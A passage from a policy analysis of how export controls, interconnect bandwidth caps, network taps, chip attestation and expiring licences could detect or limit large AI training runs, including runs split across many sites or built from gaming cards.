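| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | License | License |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | No license | License |
| H800 | 15,840 | 19.5 | 400 | No license | License |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | No license | No license |
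| RTX 4090 (gaming) | 5,285 | 8.7 | 64 | No license | Advance notice |
| RTX 4090 D (gaming) | 4,708 | 7.7 | 64 | No license | No license |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 change. It does 15% as much arithmetic as an H100, but its links are just as fast and its memory is faster. Nvidia's earlier chips for China had slower links instead. In April 2025, Nvidia disclosed that the US government now required a license for sending China the H20, or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. This restored link speed as a control, though the government imposed it through a letter to Nvidia instead of a published threshold.

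### Links inside a server and links between sites

Low-communication methods reduce the traffic between complete copies of a model but not the traffic within a copy, which is much heavier if the copy has to be split across several chips.

Training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter with a common method, so a model of 30 billion parameters needs about 480 gigabytes, six times what an H100 holds. One way to divide it is tensor parallelism, in which every chip computes a part of every layer. The chips then have to combine their partial results four times per layer, twice on the way forward and twice on the way back. Suppose the model has 60 layers, each producing 6,656 two-byte numbers per token, and eight chips process 8,192 tokens together. Each chip must send about

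$$4 \times 60 \times 8{,}192 \times 6{,}656 \times 2 \times \tfrac{7}{4} \approx 46 \text{ gigabytes}$$

where the factor 7/4 comes from the usual way of combining results among eight chips. On H100s at 40% utilization, the arithmetic takes a little under half a second.

| Connection | Speed each way | Time to send 46 GB |
|---|---|---|
| H100 links | 450 GB/s | 0.1 seconds |
| A800 or H800 links | 200 GB/s | 0.23 seconds |
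| Ordinary expansion slot (PCIe 4.0) | 32 GB/s | 1.4 seconds |
| 100-megabit internet | 0.0125 GB/s | About an hour |

Training on the H800 would take at most about a fifth longer than on the H100, and less if the chips kept computing while they sent data. This is why the 2022 limit had little effect on training. A limit near the speed of an expansion slot would have left the chips idle about three-quarters of the time. Tensor parallelism is unworkable over the internet.

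Developers can also use pipeline parallelism, which divides a model by layers so that each chip passes on only the output of its last layer. In the example, each handover would be about 109 megabytes and take nine seconds over the same internet connection. That is slow, but compression and clever scheduling could help. Kryś and colleagues list as an open question whether savings like DiLoCo's are possible for tensor or pipeline parallelism. If they are, controls on fast links inside a server will also lose much of their value.

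### Whether link speed should return

Restoring the 2022 exemption for chips with slow links would be a mistake, because low-communication training would make the exemption more useful to a developer now than it was then. Link speed makes more sense as an extra reason to require a license, as in the government's 2025 letter to Nvidia. A chip like the H20, which has modest computing speed but fast links, would then need a license, and a chip with high computing speed would need one regardless of its links.

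Even in that form, the measure would do little about training spread over many sites. It would limit how large a model each site could handle efficiently, but the sites could still merge their copies over ordinary connections. It would also raise the cost of running large models, because chips that share a model have to exchange data whenever it produces text. A government that wants to slow a rival's AI industry may welcome that. One that cares only about dangerous training runs would be restricting a lot of other work. (Capping the links of chips already in use, as a way to verify an agreement, is a separate proposal.)

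Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls could also cover the networking equipment inside servers and the bandwidth and latency (the delay before data arrives) of a chip's memory. They think this might allow more precise control over large-scale training. They discuss the idea only briefly and give no thresholds or cost estimates.

A control on the switches that connect chips inside a server would miss AMD's servers, which link their eight chips directly. It would have more effect on larger groups of chips, where direct wiring becomes impractical. A limit on memory bandwidth would mostly slow the use of models, including generating the many attempted answers that reinforcement learning requires, and would have less effect on pretraining. When a model generates text, the chip has to read every active parameter from memory for each new token, so memory bandwidth usually limits the speed.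 In pretraining, the chip reads the parameters once for thousands of tokens, so the speed depends on arithmetic instead. Limiting memory capacity seems a better way to restrict what a small site can train, because capacity determines how many chips must share one copy of the model.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's January rule on chip exports to China, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), already includes some of these properties among its conditions for case-by-case review.

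| Property | Treatment in the January 2026 rule |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed (TPP) | Must be below 21,000 |
| Total memory bandwidth | Must be below 6,500 GB/s |
| Interconnect bandwidth | Exporter declares it and a laboratory checks it, but there is no limit |
| Capacity of memory packaged with the chip | Exporter declares it and a laboratory checks it, but there is no limit |
| Memory latency | Not covered |
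| Switches inside servers | Not covered |

The bandwidth figure includes high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and the cheaper graphics memory on gaming cards. Nvidia's H200, with a TPP of about 15,800 and bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, is below both limits. A US tariff introduced in 2026 uses the same two properties to target particular products, according to JD Supra's *A Mixed Bag of Chips*. One band covers 14,000 to 17,500 TPP and 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes per second, which closely fits the H200. HBM also has its own entry in the export rules. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule on remote access does not cover that entry.

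Adding a limit on link speed or memory capacity to the January rule would add little work, because exporters already declare both and an independent US laboratory checks them, if necessary on a sample from each batch. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects the rule to lead to about 100 more applications a year and roughly 28 more hours of paperwork in total, though those hours don't include the laboratories' work.

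The January rule also limits quantity. For each product, the total TPP sent to China may not exceed half of what US customers have received. If developers can combine more chips over slow connections, the number of chips matters more and the quality of each one somewhat less. A quantity limit should therefore stay effective longer than a limit on link speed, though this one does not cap the total across products.

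### How the rules treat gaming cards

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* announced the 2023 changes, including an exemption for chips in consumer applications. The changes also included a notification requirement for "a small number of high-end gaming chips", so that the government could see where they went and prevent misuse.

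The rules treat a chip differently depending on whether a company designed or marketed it for data centers. According to CSET, officials look at features such as high-bandwidth connectors and at the company's advertising. If a chip is not for data centers, its density doesn't matter, and the exporter faces a requirement only if its TPP is 4,800 or more. The exporter must then notify the government 25 days before the first shipment to China, and the government can either let the sale proceed or require a license.

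The RTX 4090, Nvidia's fastest gaming card at the time, scored 5,285, above the rule's threshold. Nvidia first told investors that the rule would affect the card, then left it out of a second filing on chips whose restrictions were taking effect early. Thubron, in *Nvidia RTX 4090 looks to have escaped China ban*, took the omission as a sign that the card was exempt. CSET's reading fits the rule better. It says the card avoided the full license requirement, but exporting it to China still required advance notice. Outside the arms-embargoed countries and Macau, even a Chinese company's subsidiary could buy it freely, and CSET gives the examples of a Baidu subsidiary in Vietnam and a ByteDance subsidiary in the United Kingdom.

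Nvidia responded, as it had in 2022, with a version for China. The RTX 4090 D, released in December 2023, had fewer working cores and a TPP about 2% below the limit. In the next generation, the RTX 5090 has a TPP of about 6,700, while the Chinese version, the RTX 5090 D, has about 4,750, again below the limit. Nvidia later released a second Chinese version with 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 32 and a quarter less memory bandwidth, probably because of the government's new interest in memory speed.

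A gaming card below 4,800 is not a controlled chip, so it also appears to fall outside the November 2026 rule on remote access. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year*, citing the Financial Times, reported in October 2026 that Chinese companies had bought more than a million gaming and workstation cards to make up for a shortage of AI computing power. A week later, Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reported that the three companies had ordered over three million of Nvidia's new RTX PRO 5500 cards, which works out at nearly $12,000 each.

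Most of these cards don't exist yet. Stan (2026) wrote in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* that Nvidia might fill only 5% to 10% of the orders, or 150,000 to 300,000 cards. By November, supply was so short that the estimate had dropped to about 1% of orders worth $70 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*. The orders are also weak evidence that the cards would be used for training, because companies of this size need a great deal of hardware just to serve their users, and cards without fast links are better suited to that than to training.

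### How many gaming cards a 10²⁵ FLOP run would take

A rough estimate is possible for the RTX 4090. Its TPP corresponds to 330 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, but the card reaches that speed only if it adds up results at low precision. With the more accurate addition that training normally uses, it manages 165 trillion. Suppose the run lasts 100 days (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds) and the cards average 30% of that speed. The number of cards is

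$$n = \frac{10^{25}}{1.65 \times 10^{14} \times 0.3 \times 8.64 \times 10^{6}} \approx 23{,}000$$

About 3,300 H100s at 35% utilization could do the same work.

This is a lower bound for training spread over many sites. Each card has 24 gigabytes of memory, so even the 30-billion-parameter model from the earlier example needs at least 20 cards per copy, and 23,000 cards would hold more than 1,000 copies. Merging copies loses some compute, so the table includes the extra compute needed, using Epoch AI's range of about 1.5 times as much for eight copies to six times as much for 10,000.

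| Setting | Average share of top speed | Extra compute for merging | RTX 4090s needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One data center, no separate copies to merge | 30% | None | 23,000 |
| Many sites, each with 20 or more cards | 30% | 1.5 to 6 times | 35,000 to 140,000 |
| Private homes, counting hours offline | 10% | 6 times | 420,000 |

The shares of top speed are assumptions, and the one for private homes is little more than a guess. That share could be much lower if cards in different homes had to share one copy of the model. A longer run or newer cards would reduce the number of cards needed.

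For comparison, Folding@home, a volunteer science project, had about 280,000 graphics cards at its peak, according to Kryś and colleagues. They warn that its work was very different from AI training. A volunteer run at 10²⁵ FLOP would need one of the largest pools of home computers ever assembled, and its members would have to stay for months. A company that put the cards in racks would find such a run much easier. If the million cards that Chinese companies bought were as good as RTX 4090s, they would be enough for several such runs, even at the top of the range for training across many sites.

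### Extending controls or reporting to gaming cards

The best reason to extend the rules is that the exemption depends on how the seller designs and advertises a card, even though the risk comes from how the buyer uses it. ByteDance, for example, is buying workstation cards for purposes other than gaming. Gaming cards can also be cheap for the computing power they provide. At the RTX 4090's launch price of $1,599, the 23,000 cards would cost about $37 million, compared with more than $80 million for 3,300 H100s at $25,000 each. Servers would add to both figures, and would add more for the gaming cards because there are seven times as many.

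At full speed, an RTX 4090 does about a quarter as much training arithmetic per watt as an H100, and the 23,000 cards alone would draw around 10 megawatts. Gaming cards also have little memory, which forces developers to split models into many pieces over slow connections. Companies with access to data center chips therefore have little reason to train on gaming cards. These drawbacks matter less to a company that can't get anything better, or to volunteers who already own the cards. But even volunteer networks have relied on data center chips for their larger runs, such as INTELLECT-1, whose contributors used H100s.

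Controlling the cards one buyer at a time would be laborious. Micro Center, a US electronics chain, has started doing something similar on its own. Morales (2026) reports in *Micro Center requires photo ID and signed no-export pledge* that the store asks RTX 5090 buyers for photo identification, the place where they will install the card and a signed promise not to export it. TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026) adds that the policy follows federal guidance on preventing diversion, but that the declaration doesn't appear to be a legal requirement. The store learns only where the card goes first, so its record becomes outdated if the buyer resells the card, and no one is going to inspect a few million homes to correct such records.

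Rules that count total capacity can also produce strange results. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a large gaming café could have to register, because 48 RTX 4090s reach the 16-H100 registration limit when measured in TPP. In training, those 48 cards would do the work of about eight H100s, because TPP uses the low-precision speed. A regulator that wanted to include gaming cards would need a different conversion rate for them, or an exemption for places where people use them to play games.

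Bulk sales are easier to control. Requiring sellers to report any customer who buys more than 1,000 high-end cards in a year would reveal every order of the kind Reuters describes without affecting gamers. A developer could split its purchases, but even the 23,000 cards in the most favorable case would take 24 buyers, each staying just below the limit. The government could go further and apply the data center thresholds whenever an exporter knows that the cards are going into a data center. The RTX 4090 D has a density of 7.7, above the 5.92 limit, so it would then need a full license for China.

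But such a rule would also cut off sales to customers who only run models, and it would push them toward Chinese chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese production doubled in 2026 but still could not keep up with demand. As long as Nvidia can fill only a small part of its Chinese orders, a stricter rule would have little immediate effect. Reporting bulk sales is cheap enough to begin now, before officials decide on a license requirement, and it would give them some idea of whether buyers are assembling these cards into training clusters.

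Neither measure would affect volunteer networks much. Their members bought their graphics cards one at a time, often years ago and in countries that no export control covers. Kryś and colleagues call for a precise estimate of how much computing power such cards could supply. A regulator would need that estimate before deciding whether the networks justify any rule about the cards themselves. For now, a network's operators are far easier to find than the people who lend it their hardware.

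## Limiting the bandwidth between chips in use

Export rules on link speed affect which chips a developer can buy. A government could also restrict how fast chips exchange data once they are running in a data center. The aim would be to let the operator serve a finished model to users while making it impractical to train a large new one across the same chips. Under an international agreement to halt large training runs, companies could then keep selling access to their existing models and show other countries that they were not training new ones.

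### Fixed sets and adjustable caps

Kulp and colleagues introduced the idea in 2024 as the "Fixed Set". The manufacturer assembles chips into a pod. The chips exchange data at full speed within the pod but very slowly with anything outside it. A pod can still run a finished model, because the model fits in one pod and users' questions and the model's answers take up little data. A frontier training run needs many pods, which would spend nearly all their time waiting for one another's updates. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists selling chips in fixed sets as one way to enforce conditions on exports.

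A permanently closed set is awkward to run, because chips in large clusters fail regularly and the operator has to replace them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a more flexible version, in which every chip has a cryptographic identity and communicates with only a limited number of others. A regulator could raise that number for an approved project. Both versions are vulnerable to an evader who compromises even a few devices, because those devices could carry merged updates between pods.

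*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adapts the idea to chips that data centers already own. The operator would divide them into pods of 128 H100s and connect the pods through equipment with a fast setting of about 400 gigabits per second and a slow one of 1 megabit per second. Inspectors could confirm the setting with cameras and surprise visits, without seeing any code or data. The change would be easy to undo if large training runs became acceptable again, but also if a country decided to leave the agreement.

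### How much data training and serving need

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, illustrate the difference with DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. In ordinary training, each group of chips sends out a full gradient at every step and receives one back. At two bytes per number, that is

$$671 \times 10^{9} \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 1.34 \text{ TB}$$

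in each direction. If a step takes 10 seconds, the average is about 1.3 × 10¹¹ bytes per second. For serving, they assume that each chip handles up to 10,000 tokens per second and that a token takes two bytes. A group of 72 chips then needs

$$72 \times 10{,}000 \times 2 \approx 1.4 \times 10^{6} \text{ bytes per second}$$

Low-communication training falls between the two. With one exchange every 500 steps, the same 1.34 TB is spread over 5,000 seconds.

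| Activity | Average traffic each way (bytes per second) | Multiple of serving |
|---|---|---|
| Training, synchronizing at every step | 1.3 × 10¹¹ | About 93,000 |
| Training, synchronizing every 500 steps | 2.7 × 10⁸ | About 190 |
| Serving users | 1.4 × 10⁶ | 1 |

Published methods for compressing the updates narrow what remains of the gap, and could close most of it.

The serving figure also assumes unusually compact messages. Chatbot services often send each token with a block of descriptive text. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* puts this block at about 250 bytes. With that text included, 256 chips serving users would send out 96 megabytes per second, and a group of 72 would send out 27. Training with rare synchronization would then need only about ten times as much traffic as serving. An operator could restore the wider gap by adding the descriptive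 text outside the capped group.

### A prototype on four chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin published a working prototype in July 2026. They used two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, joined by a 100-gigabit link. For training, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter language model and a 3.7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. For serving, they ran a 70-billion-parameter language model, an image generator and a video generator. A program on each server recorded the traffic, and an alert went off if the traffic exceeded 1 megabyte per second (MB/s) for a sustained period or 2 gigabytes in an hour.

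| Workload | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2,000 to 3,000 MB/s |
| DiLoCo, synchronizing every 500 steps | Almost none, with bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 0.7 MB/s |
| Generating text | About 0.01 MB/s |

Video generation needed less bandwidth than image generation because the chips spend longer computing each clip. This eased an earlier concern that a bandwidth cap would allow only text generation.

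DiLoCo reduced the total traffic of a training run from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the monitor still flagged the run because its bursts were far above the limit. The comparison somewhat overstates DiLoCo's savings, since the ordinary run used a method that moves parameters as well as gradients between servers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not try the streaming version of DiLoCo, for which the hourly total would be a better test than the bursts.

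They recommend the same 1 MB/s as a hard limit, which would slow a large run severely. For the 671-billion-parameter model, one full exchange would take more than 15 days, compared with 83 minutes of computing between exchanges. Smaller models have proportionally smaller updates, so the limit would slow them less.

The experiment was tiny, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge. Companies often spread one copy of a model over dozens of chips in many servers, and those servers exchange a lot of data even when the model is only responding to users. A real limit would have to apply to data entering and leaving the whole group of servers, not each server. The prototype also ran entirely in software on the operator's own machines, so a dishonest operator could easily falsify the readings.

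More fundamentally, Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether a limit would stop two newer training methods. Most of the work in reinforcement learning creates much the same traffic as serving users, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common form of fine-tuning, changes so few parameters that its updates are small. A cap is therefore better evidence against an operator pretraining a large new model than against it improving an existing one.

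### Where to set the cap

The proposed caps differ by a factor of 1,000. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes the lowest, 1 megabit (0.125 megabytes) per second for a pod of 128 chips. This is slightly above the 0.085 megabytes per second that the report estimates such a pod needs for text. The report assumes that distributed training could work with a ten-thousandth of the usual traffic, and sets the cap so that even this kind of run would take about 100 times as long.

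A cap that low also makes it hard to load a model. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, would take about 75 days to reach the chips. The report suggests switching to full speed briefly, perhaps once every 48 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that an operator could instead send the model through a server that the inspectors trust, which would check that the file contained an approved model. Using the server seems safer, because an unsupervised period at full speed would also let pods exchange updates.

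*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, from Lucid Computing, a company developing such a system, has the highest cap, at 1 gigabit (125 megabytes) per second for a pod of 72 GB200 chips. This leaves room for users who send many images, which could take 30 to 60 megabytes per second. But in the 671-billion-parameter example, training with an exchange every 500 steps needs only about twice the cap, so the cap alone would do little to prevent it.

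Lucid Computing relies on two further restrictions. Each pod would have just enough memory to serve today's largest models, and training one copy of a model ten times larger would take the memory of 36 to 71 pods. A router would also send requests to pods at random, so that one pod could not pass its work to a chosen partner. The company estimates that training the larger model would take at least 350 times as long. An AI model produced that estimate, and nobody has yet built the system or tried to defeat it. Lucid Computing concedes that the guarantee is weaker for models smaller than the current frontier.

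A bandwidth cap also does not prevent training inside a pod. At 40% utilization, 128 H100s could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. Lucid Computing's 72 newer chips, using 8-bit numbers, could reach 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk. An agreement would need to limit each pod's total computing power, because a limit on the number of chips would allow more computing power with each new generation.

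Honest operators would lose flexibility. Under Lucid Computing's design, a pod becomes a "pure inference appliance" that only answers requests. When a model needs to search the web or run code, a machine outside the pod must do it and return the result as a new request. The random router may send that request to a different pod, which must process the whole conversation again. Companies that mostly serve text could adapt fairly easily, but researchers could no longer use the chips to debug programs, install software as needed or fine-tune models. Much of a developer's computing goes into such experiments, so developers would need some uncapped chips, which inspectors would have to watch more closely.

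### Software, hardware and network taps

Caps are only as reliable as the equipment that enforces them. Engineers could install software like the prototype's in a few person-weeks, which makes it suitable for a company that wants to show good faith. Signed hardware readings would make its reports harder to forge. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also point to a 2026 prototype by the engineering firm Amodo. It uses network cards with their own processors to limit traffic at each server tray, the removable unit that holds a few chips in a rack. A separate device should be harder for the operator to manipulate than a program on the main computer, but inspectors would still have to check the device and look for cables that bypass it.

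A network tap goes further by recording what the chips exchange. It copies the traffic on a cable and calculates a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of each message. The inspectors receive only the fingerprints and the times, while the operator keeps the messages. Later the inspectors choose some fingerprints at random, and the operator has to supply the matching messages to a secure facility, which reruns the declared work and compares the results. Even if only one record in 1,000 were false, a sample of 3,200 would probably include at least one:

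$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{3200} \approx 96\%$$

| Method | What inspectors learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Software monitor or limit | Amount and timing of traffic | The operator can falsify it |
| Hardware limit at each tray | That traffic stayed below the cap | Hidden connections, training that needs little traffic |
| Network tap with reruns | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | Complexity, secret work whose results never cross a tap |

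According to *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a system based on taps could also check that an operator runs only approved models. A bandwidth limit cannot distinguish one model from another.

Taps are cheapest where a data center connects to the outside world. Cankaya estimates that taps there would add less than 0.01% to the data center's cost, compared with 0.2% to 1.5% for taps on the optical links between its chips. Neither figure includes the cost of the secure facility. Taps on the optical links would also miss some traffic, because many racks connect their chips with copper wires. Inspectors can split the light in an optical fiber without disturbing the signal, but tapping copper takes special hardware and the manufacturer's help. Some of Google's pods contain more than 9,000 chips, so a whole frontier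 run could take place inside one pod without crossing a tap between pods.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for the outer connection that two rival states could both accept. An optical splitter lets the operator see every bit sent to the inspectors and confirm that they receive only fingerprints. The device also rewrites the addressing information and timing of messages, where an operator could otherwise hide data. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months. The device would not stop secret work inside the building, but it would make the results hard to get out. Inspectors would still need to search for hidden cables and radios. Reruns are also a problem because AI computations do not always give exactly the same result twice.

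Hardware caps seem better for an agreement that has to take effect quickly, because they use mature components and do not require a facility that both sides trust with their models. Taps could follow once somebody has shown that reruns work reliably on large models.

### Capping ordinary internet connections

All these measures work only at known sites that inspectors can enter. For small, unregistered sites, a government could try to slow the public internet connections between them. Rahman simulated how much hardware an evader with such sites would need to reach 10²⁵ FLOP at different connection speeds.

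| Connection at each site | Estimated hardware cost |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | $13 million |
| 300 megabits per second | $19 million |
| 100 megabits per second | $31 million |
| 30 megabits per second | $119 million |
| 10 megabits per second | $2.8 billion |

A cap of 10 megabits per second would make evasion about 90 times as expensive as it is at 100. The prototype's limit is similar, at 1 MB/s (8 megabits per second), but a cap is easier to enforce in a declared data center, where inspectors know which chips it applies to and can check every cable. On the public internet, they would have to slow down everyone or find the evader first. A site with hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of chips can easily pay for a faster connection, and Rahman points out that there are too many broadband customers to audit.

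Capping everyone's bandwidth would hurt the public far more than it would hurt an evader with a large budget. A 100-gigabyte backup takes about four hours at the average US household's upload speed, but would take 22 hours under a cap of 10 megabits per second. Rahman considers such a cap politically unacceptable and expects low-communication training to remain workable even at lower speeds. Exempting businesses would not help much, because a front company could apply on the same grounds as a hospital that sends scans or a studio that uploads film.

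## Chips that attest to where they are and what they do

Attestation could reach smaller and more distant sites than bandwidth caps or network taps can, because each chip produces its own evidence, a cryptographically signed statement about its identity, location, software or activity. A regulator who trusts the signature can check it from another country. Recent chips can already produce the simplest of these statements. A statement that a chip helped train a particular model would be the most useful for finding a training run split across sites, but it has only been proposed.

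| Claim | What the chip signs | Who checks it | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is genuine | A random number, using a key installed at the factory | The manufacturer | In use on recent Nvidia chips |
| It is in a certain region | A reply to a timed message | Whoever runs the reference servers | In use, but imprecise |
| It runs certain software | Fingerprints of its firmware and settings | The manufacturer | In use for firmware, unsolved for customers' programs |
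| It did a certain amount of work | A running total of operations | A regulator | Designed |
| It took part in a certain training run | Fingerprints of the model's parameters | Inspectors | Designed |

### Identity and software

A chip that supports attestation holds a secret key that is meant never to leave it, and the manufacturer vouches for that key with a certificate. To check the chip, a server sends it a random number. The chip calculates fingerprints (hashes) of its firmware, the low-level software that controls it, and signs them and the number with the key. Including the number prevents the chip's owner from replaying an old answer.

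Nvidia offers this check in Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for owners and tenants of its data center chips. A program on the host computer collects the signed fingerprints and sends them to Nvidia, which compares them with the values it recorded when it built the firmware. The check runs daily or on request and returns a pass or a fail. It works on the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The service also monitors older Hopper chips, including the H100, but does not offer attestation for them.

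Passing attestation shows that the chip is real and its firmware unaltered, but not what the customer is running. Intel, which sells a similar service, warns that checking only the AI chip is incomplete and prefers to check the host processor as well. Even then, a regulator would have to work out from the code whether a program does what its owner declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), lists this among the unsolved problems, because an owner may deliberately make the code hard to interpret.

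Fleet Intelligence also transmits power draw, temperature, errors and network activity. Nvidia describes signatures for the firmware check but not for these readings. The program that gathers the readings runs on the operator's computer, so the forgery that Monfared and colleagues warn of remains possible. Nvidia publishes the program's source code, so customers can see what it collects, but a distant regulator can't tell whether an operator is using the published version.

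### Location from signal delay

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber. If a server sends a chip a message and the signed reply arrives t milliseconds later, the signal has covered the distance twice, so the chip can be no farther away than

$$d_{\max} = \frac{200 \times t}{2} = 100\,t \text{ km}$$

Suppose an operator says a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a reference server in Singapore. If the chip's reply takes 6 milliseconds, the chip must be within 600 km of the server. It could not be in Guangzhou, in southern China, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

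Indirect cables, busy routers and the signing itself all add delay, which can make a chip seem farther away than it is but never nearer. Only a fast reply is therefore strong evidence of a chip's location. Comparing replies to several servers narrows down where the chip could be. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, as reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026). An error of that size corresponds to a difference of only a third of a millisecond in reply time.

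Location attestation has two weaknesses besides its physical limits. Someone who extracts a chip's key can copy it to another device at the approved location, which then responds in the chip's place. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip, so the regulator learns that it has stopped reporting but not where it went. Missing reports are useful evidence if chips normally report every day, but less useful if many honest operators keep their chips offline for security.

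Nvidia's tool combines signal delay with other server readings, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The tool began as an optional feature, but on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require it at "neoclouds" (companies specializing in AI chip rental) outside the United States. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes Nvidia as wanting to help combat "possible smuggling and diversion". The tool covers more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which models it includes or what happens to operators that refuse.

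The benefit is modest for split training. A location check cannot distinguish neighboring data centers or identify the tenant, and a developer with 250 small sites in permitted countries would pass every time. But a regulator could at least learn from the records that those sites exist, which satellite images and power data might not reveal.

### Licenses that expire

Kulp and colleagues, who proposed the Fixed Set, also described "offline licensing" in 2024. Each chip would carry a license for a limited time or a limited number of operations. When the license ran out, the chip would stop or slow down until its owner installed a new one that the regulator had signed for use only on that chip. The owner could load it from a memory stick, so the chip would not need an internet connection. A smuggled chip would stop working once its license ran out.

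Licenses based on operations would also count compute in a way that splitting doesn't affect. An H100 at 40% utilization performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. If each license covered that amount, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would use up

$$\frac{10^{25}}{3.1 \times 10^{21}} \approx 3{,}200 \text{ licenses}$$

whether the chips were in one building or at 200 sites of 16. The regulator could add up the licenses that each owner requested. It still wouldn't know whether the chips were training one model or many, and it would see the chips' owner, not a customer who rented them.

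The drawback of an expiring license is that it can be used to shut a chip off. A government could refuse renewals during a trade dispute, and a thief with the signing key could issue unlimited licenses. A firmware flaw might let an attacker disable thousands of chips at once, including those serving a hospital or a power company. Chips that only report on themselves pose much less of this risk, though the reporting software can have flaws too. Baker and colleagues urge caution with any verification tool that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve each enforcement action. A license that slowed a chip instead of stopping it would do less harm if something went wrong.

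TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling* describes Nvidia's location verification tool as having no kill switch or other means of disabling chips remotely. Nvidia has also denied allegations by Chinese authorities that its products contain backdoors and kill switches, according to Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location*. The company has a commercial reason to reject such features, since foreign customers may avoid chips that Washington can turn off, but the security concern is also real.

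### Flexible guarantees

A license can enforce only a simple limit. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more adaptable system, in which a separate "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip would monitor the chip's activity and check that it follows agreed rules. A secure enclosure would protect both from tampering. The parties could update the rules later, for instance to raise a compute limit, without replacing the hardware. The study was commissioned by ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research.

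The technical volume, Petrie and Aarne's *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), covers changes to new chips, retrofits to existing ones, and versions that need only new firmware or software. One option is to encrypt the links between chips so that only an approved group can work together. To restrict low-communication training, this option would have to cover the ordinary network connection. The guarantee processor would then have to distinguish training traffic from all the other data a server sends.

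The proposal is attractive for an agreement between rivals because it could verify and enforce a rule without sending anyone the code or the model. It is also the furthest from use. It would work only if a government with physical possession of the chip couldn't defeat the processor or its enclosure, and if both sides believed that the manufacturer had not hidden a backdoor.

### Shavit's design for verifying training

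The idea of having chips record which models they train goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). In its design, chips log traces of their work, owners keep records that explain those traces, and a directory lists who owns each chip.

The chip's firmware would pause the work at random moments, about once every ten days, and copy the part of the model in the chip's memory. The owner would keep the copy, and the firmware would save only a hash of it, either on the chip or with a server that the inspectors trust. The timing has to be random because otherwise an owner could swap in a harmless model just before each copy is made.

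For each snapshot, the owner would have to produce a training transcript listing the data, the settings and a series of saved versions of the model. Inspectors would choose a few stretches of the transcript and rerun the training from one saved version to check that the result was close to the next. They could not demand an exact match, since repeating the same training gives slightly different results. As with network taps, the reruns would happen on chips that both sides trust, so the inspectors would see whether the checks succeeded but not the data or the model.

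A determined owner could tamper with the logging, since unlimited physical access is enough to defeat most chip security. Shavit therefore relies on inspecting a random sample of chips, on the grounds that most physical attacks leave visible damage. If n of an owner's C chips take part in a prohibited run, and each has probability q of having logged a snapshot, the number of inspections needed to find at least one with probability p is

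$$S = \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln\left(1 - \frac{n}{C}\,q\right)}$$

A run of about 10²⁵ FLOP would occupy 314 H100s at full speed for a year. With a snapshot every ten days on average, a chip has a 95% chance of logging at least one in a month. If the owner has 100,000 chips and inspectors want a 90% chance of success, they need

$$S = \frac{\ln(0.1)}{\ln(1 - 0.00314 \times 0.95)} \approx 770$$

inspections over the year. Snapshots from before the run crosses the legal threshold prove nothing, so the guarantee applies only to runs that go on to reach twice the threshold.

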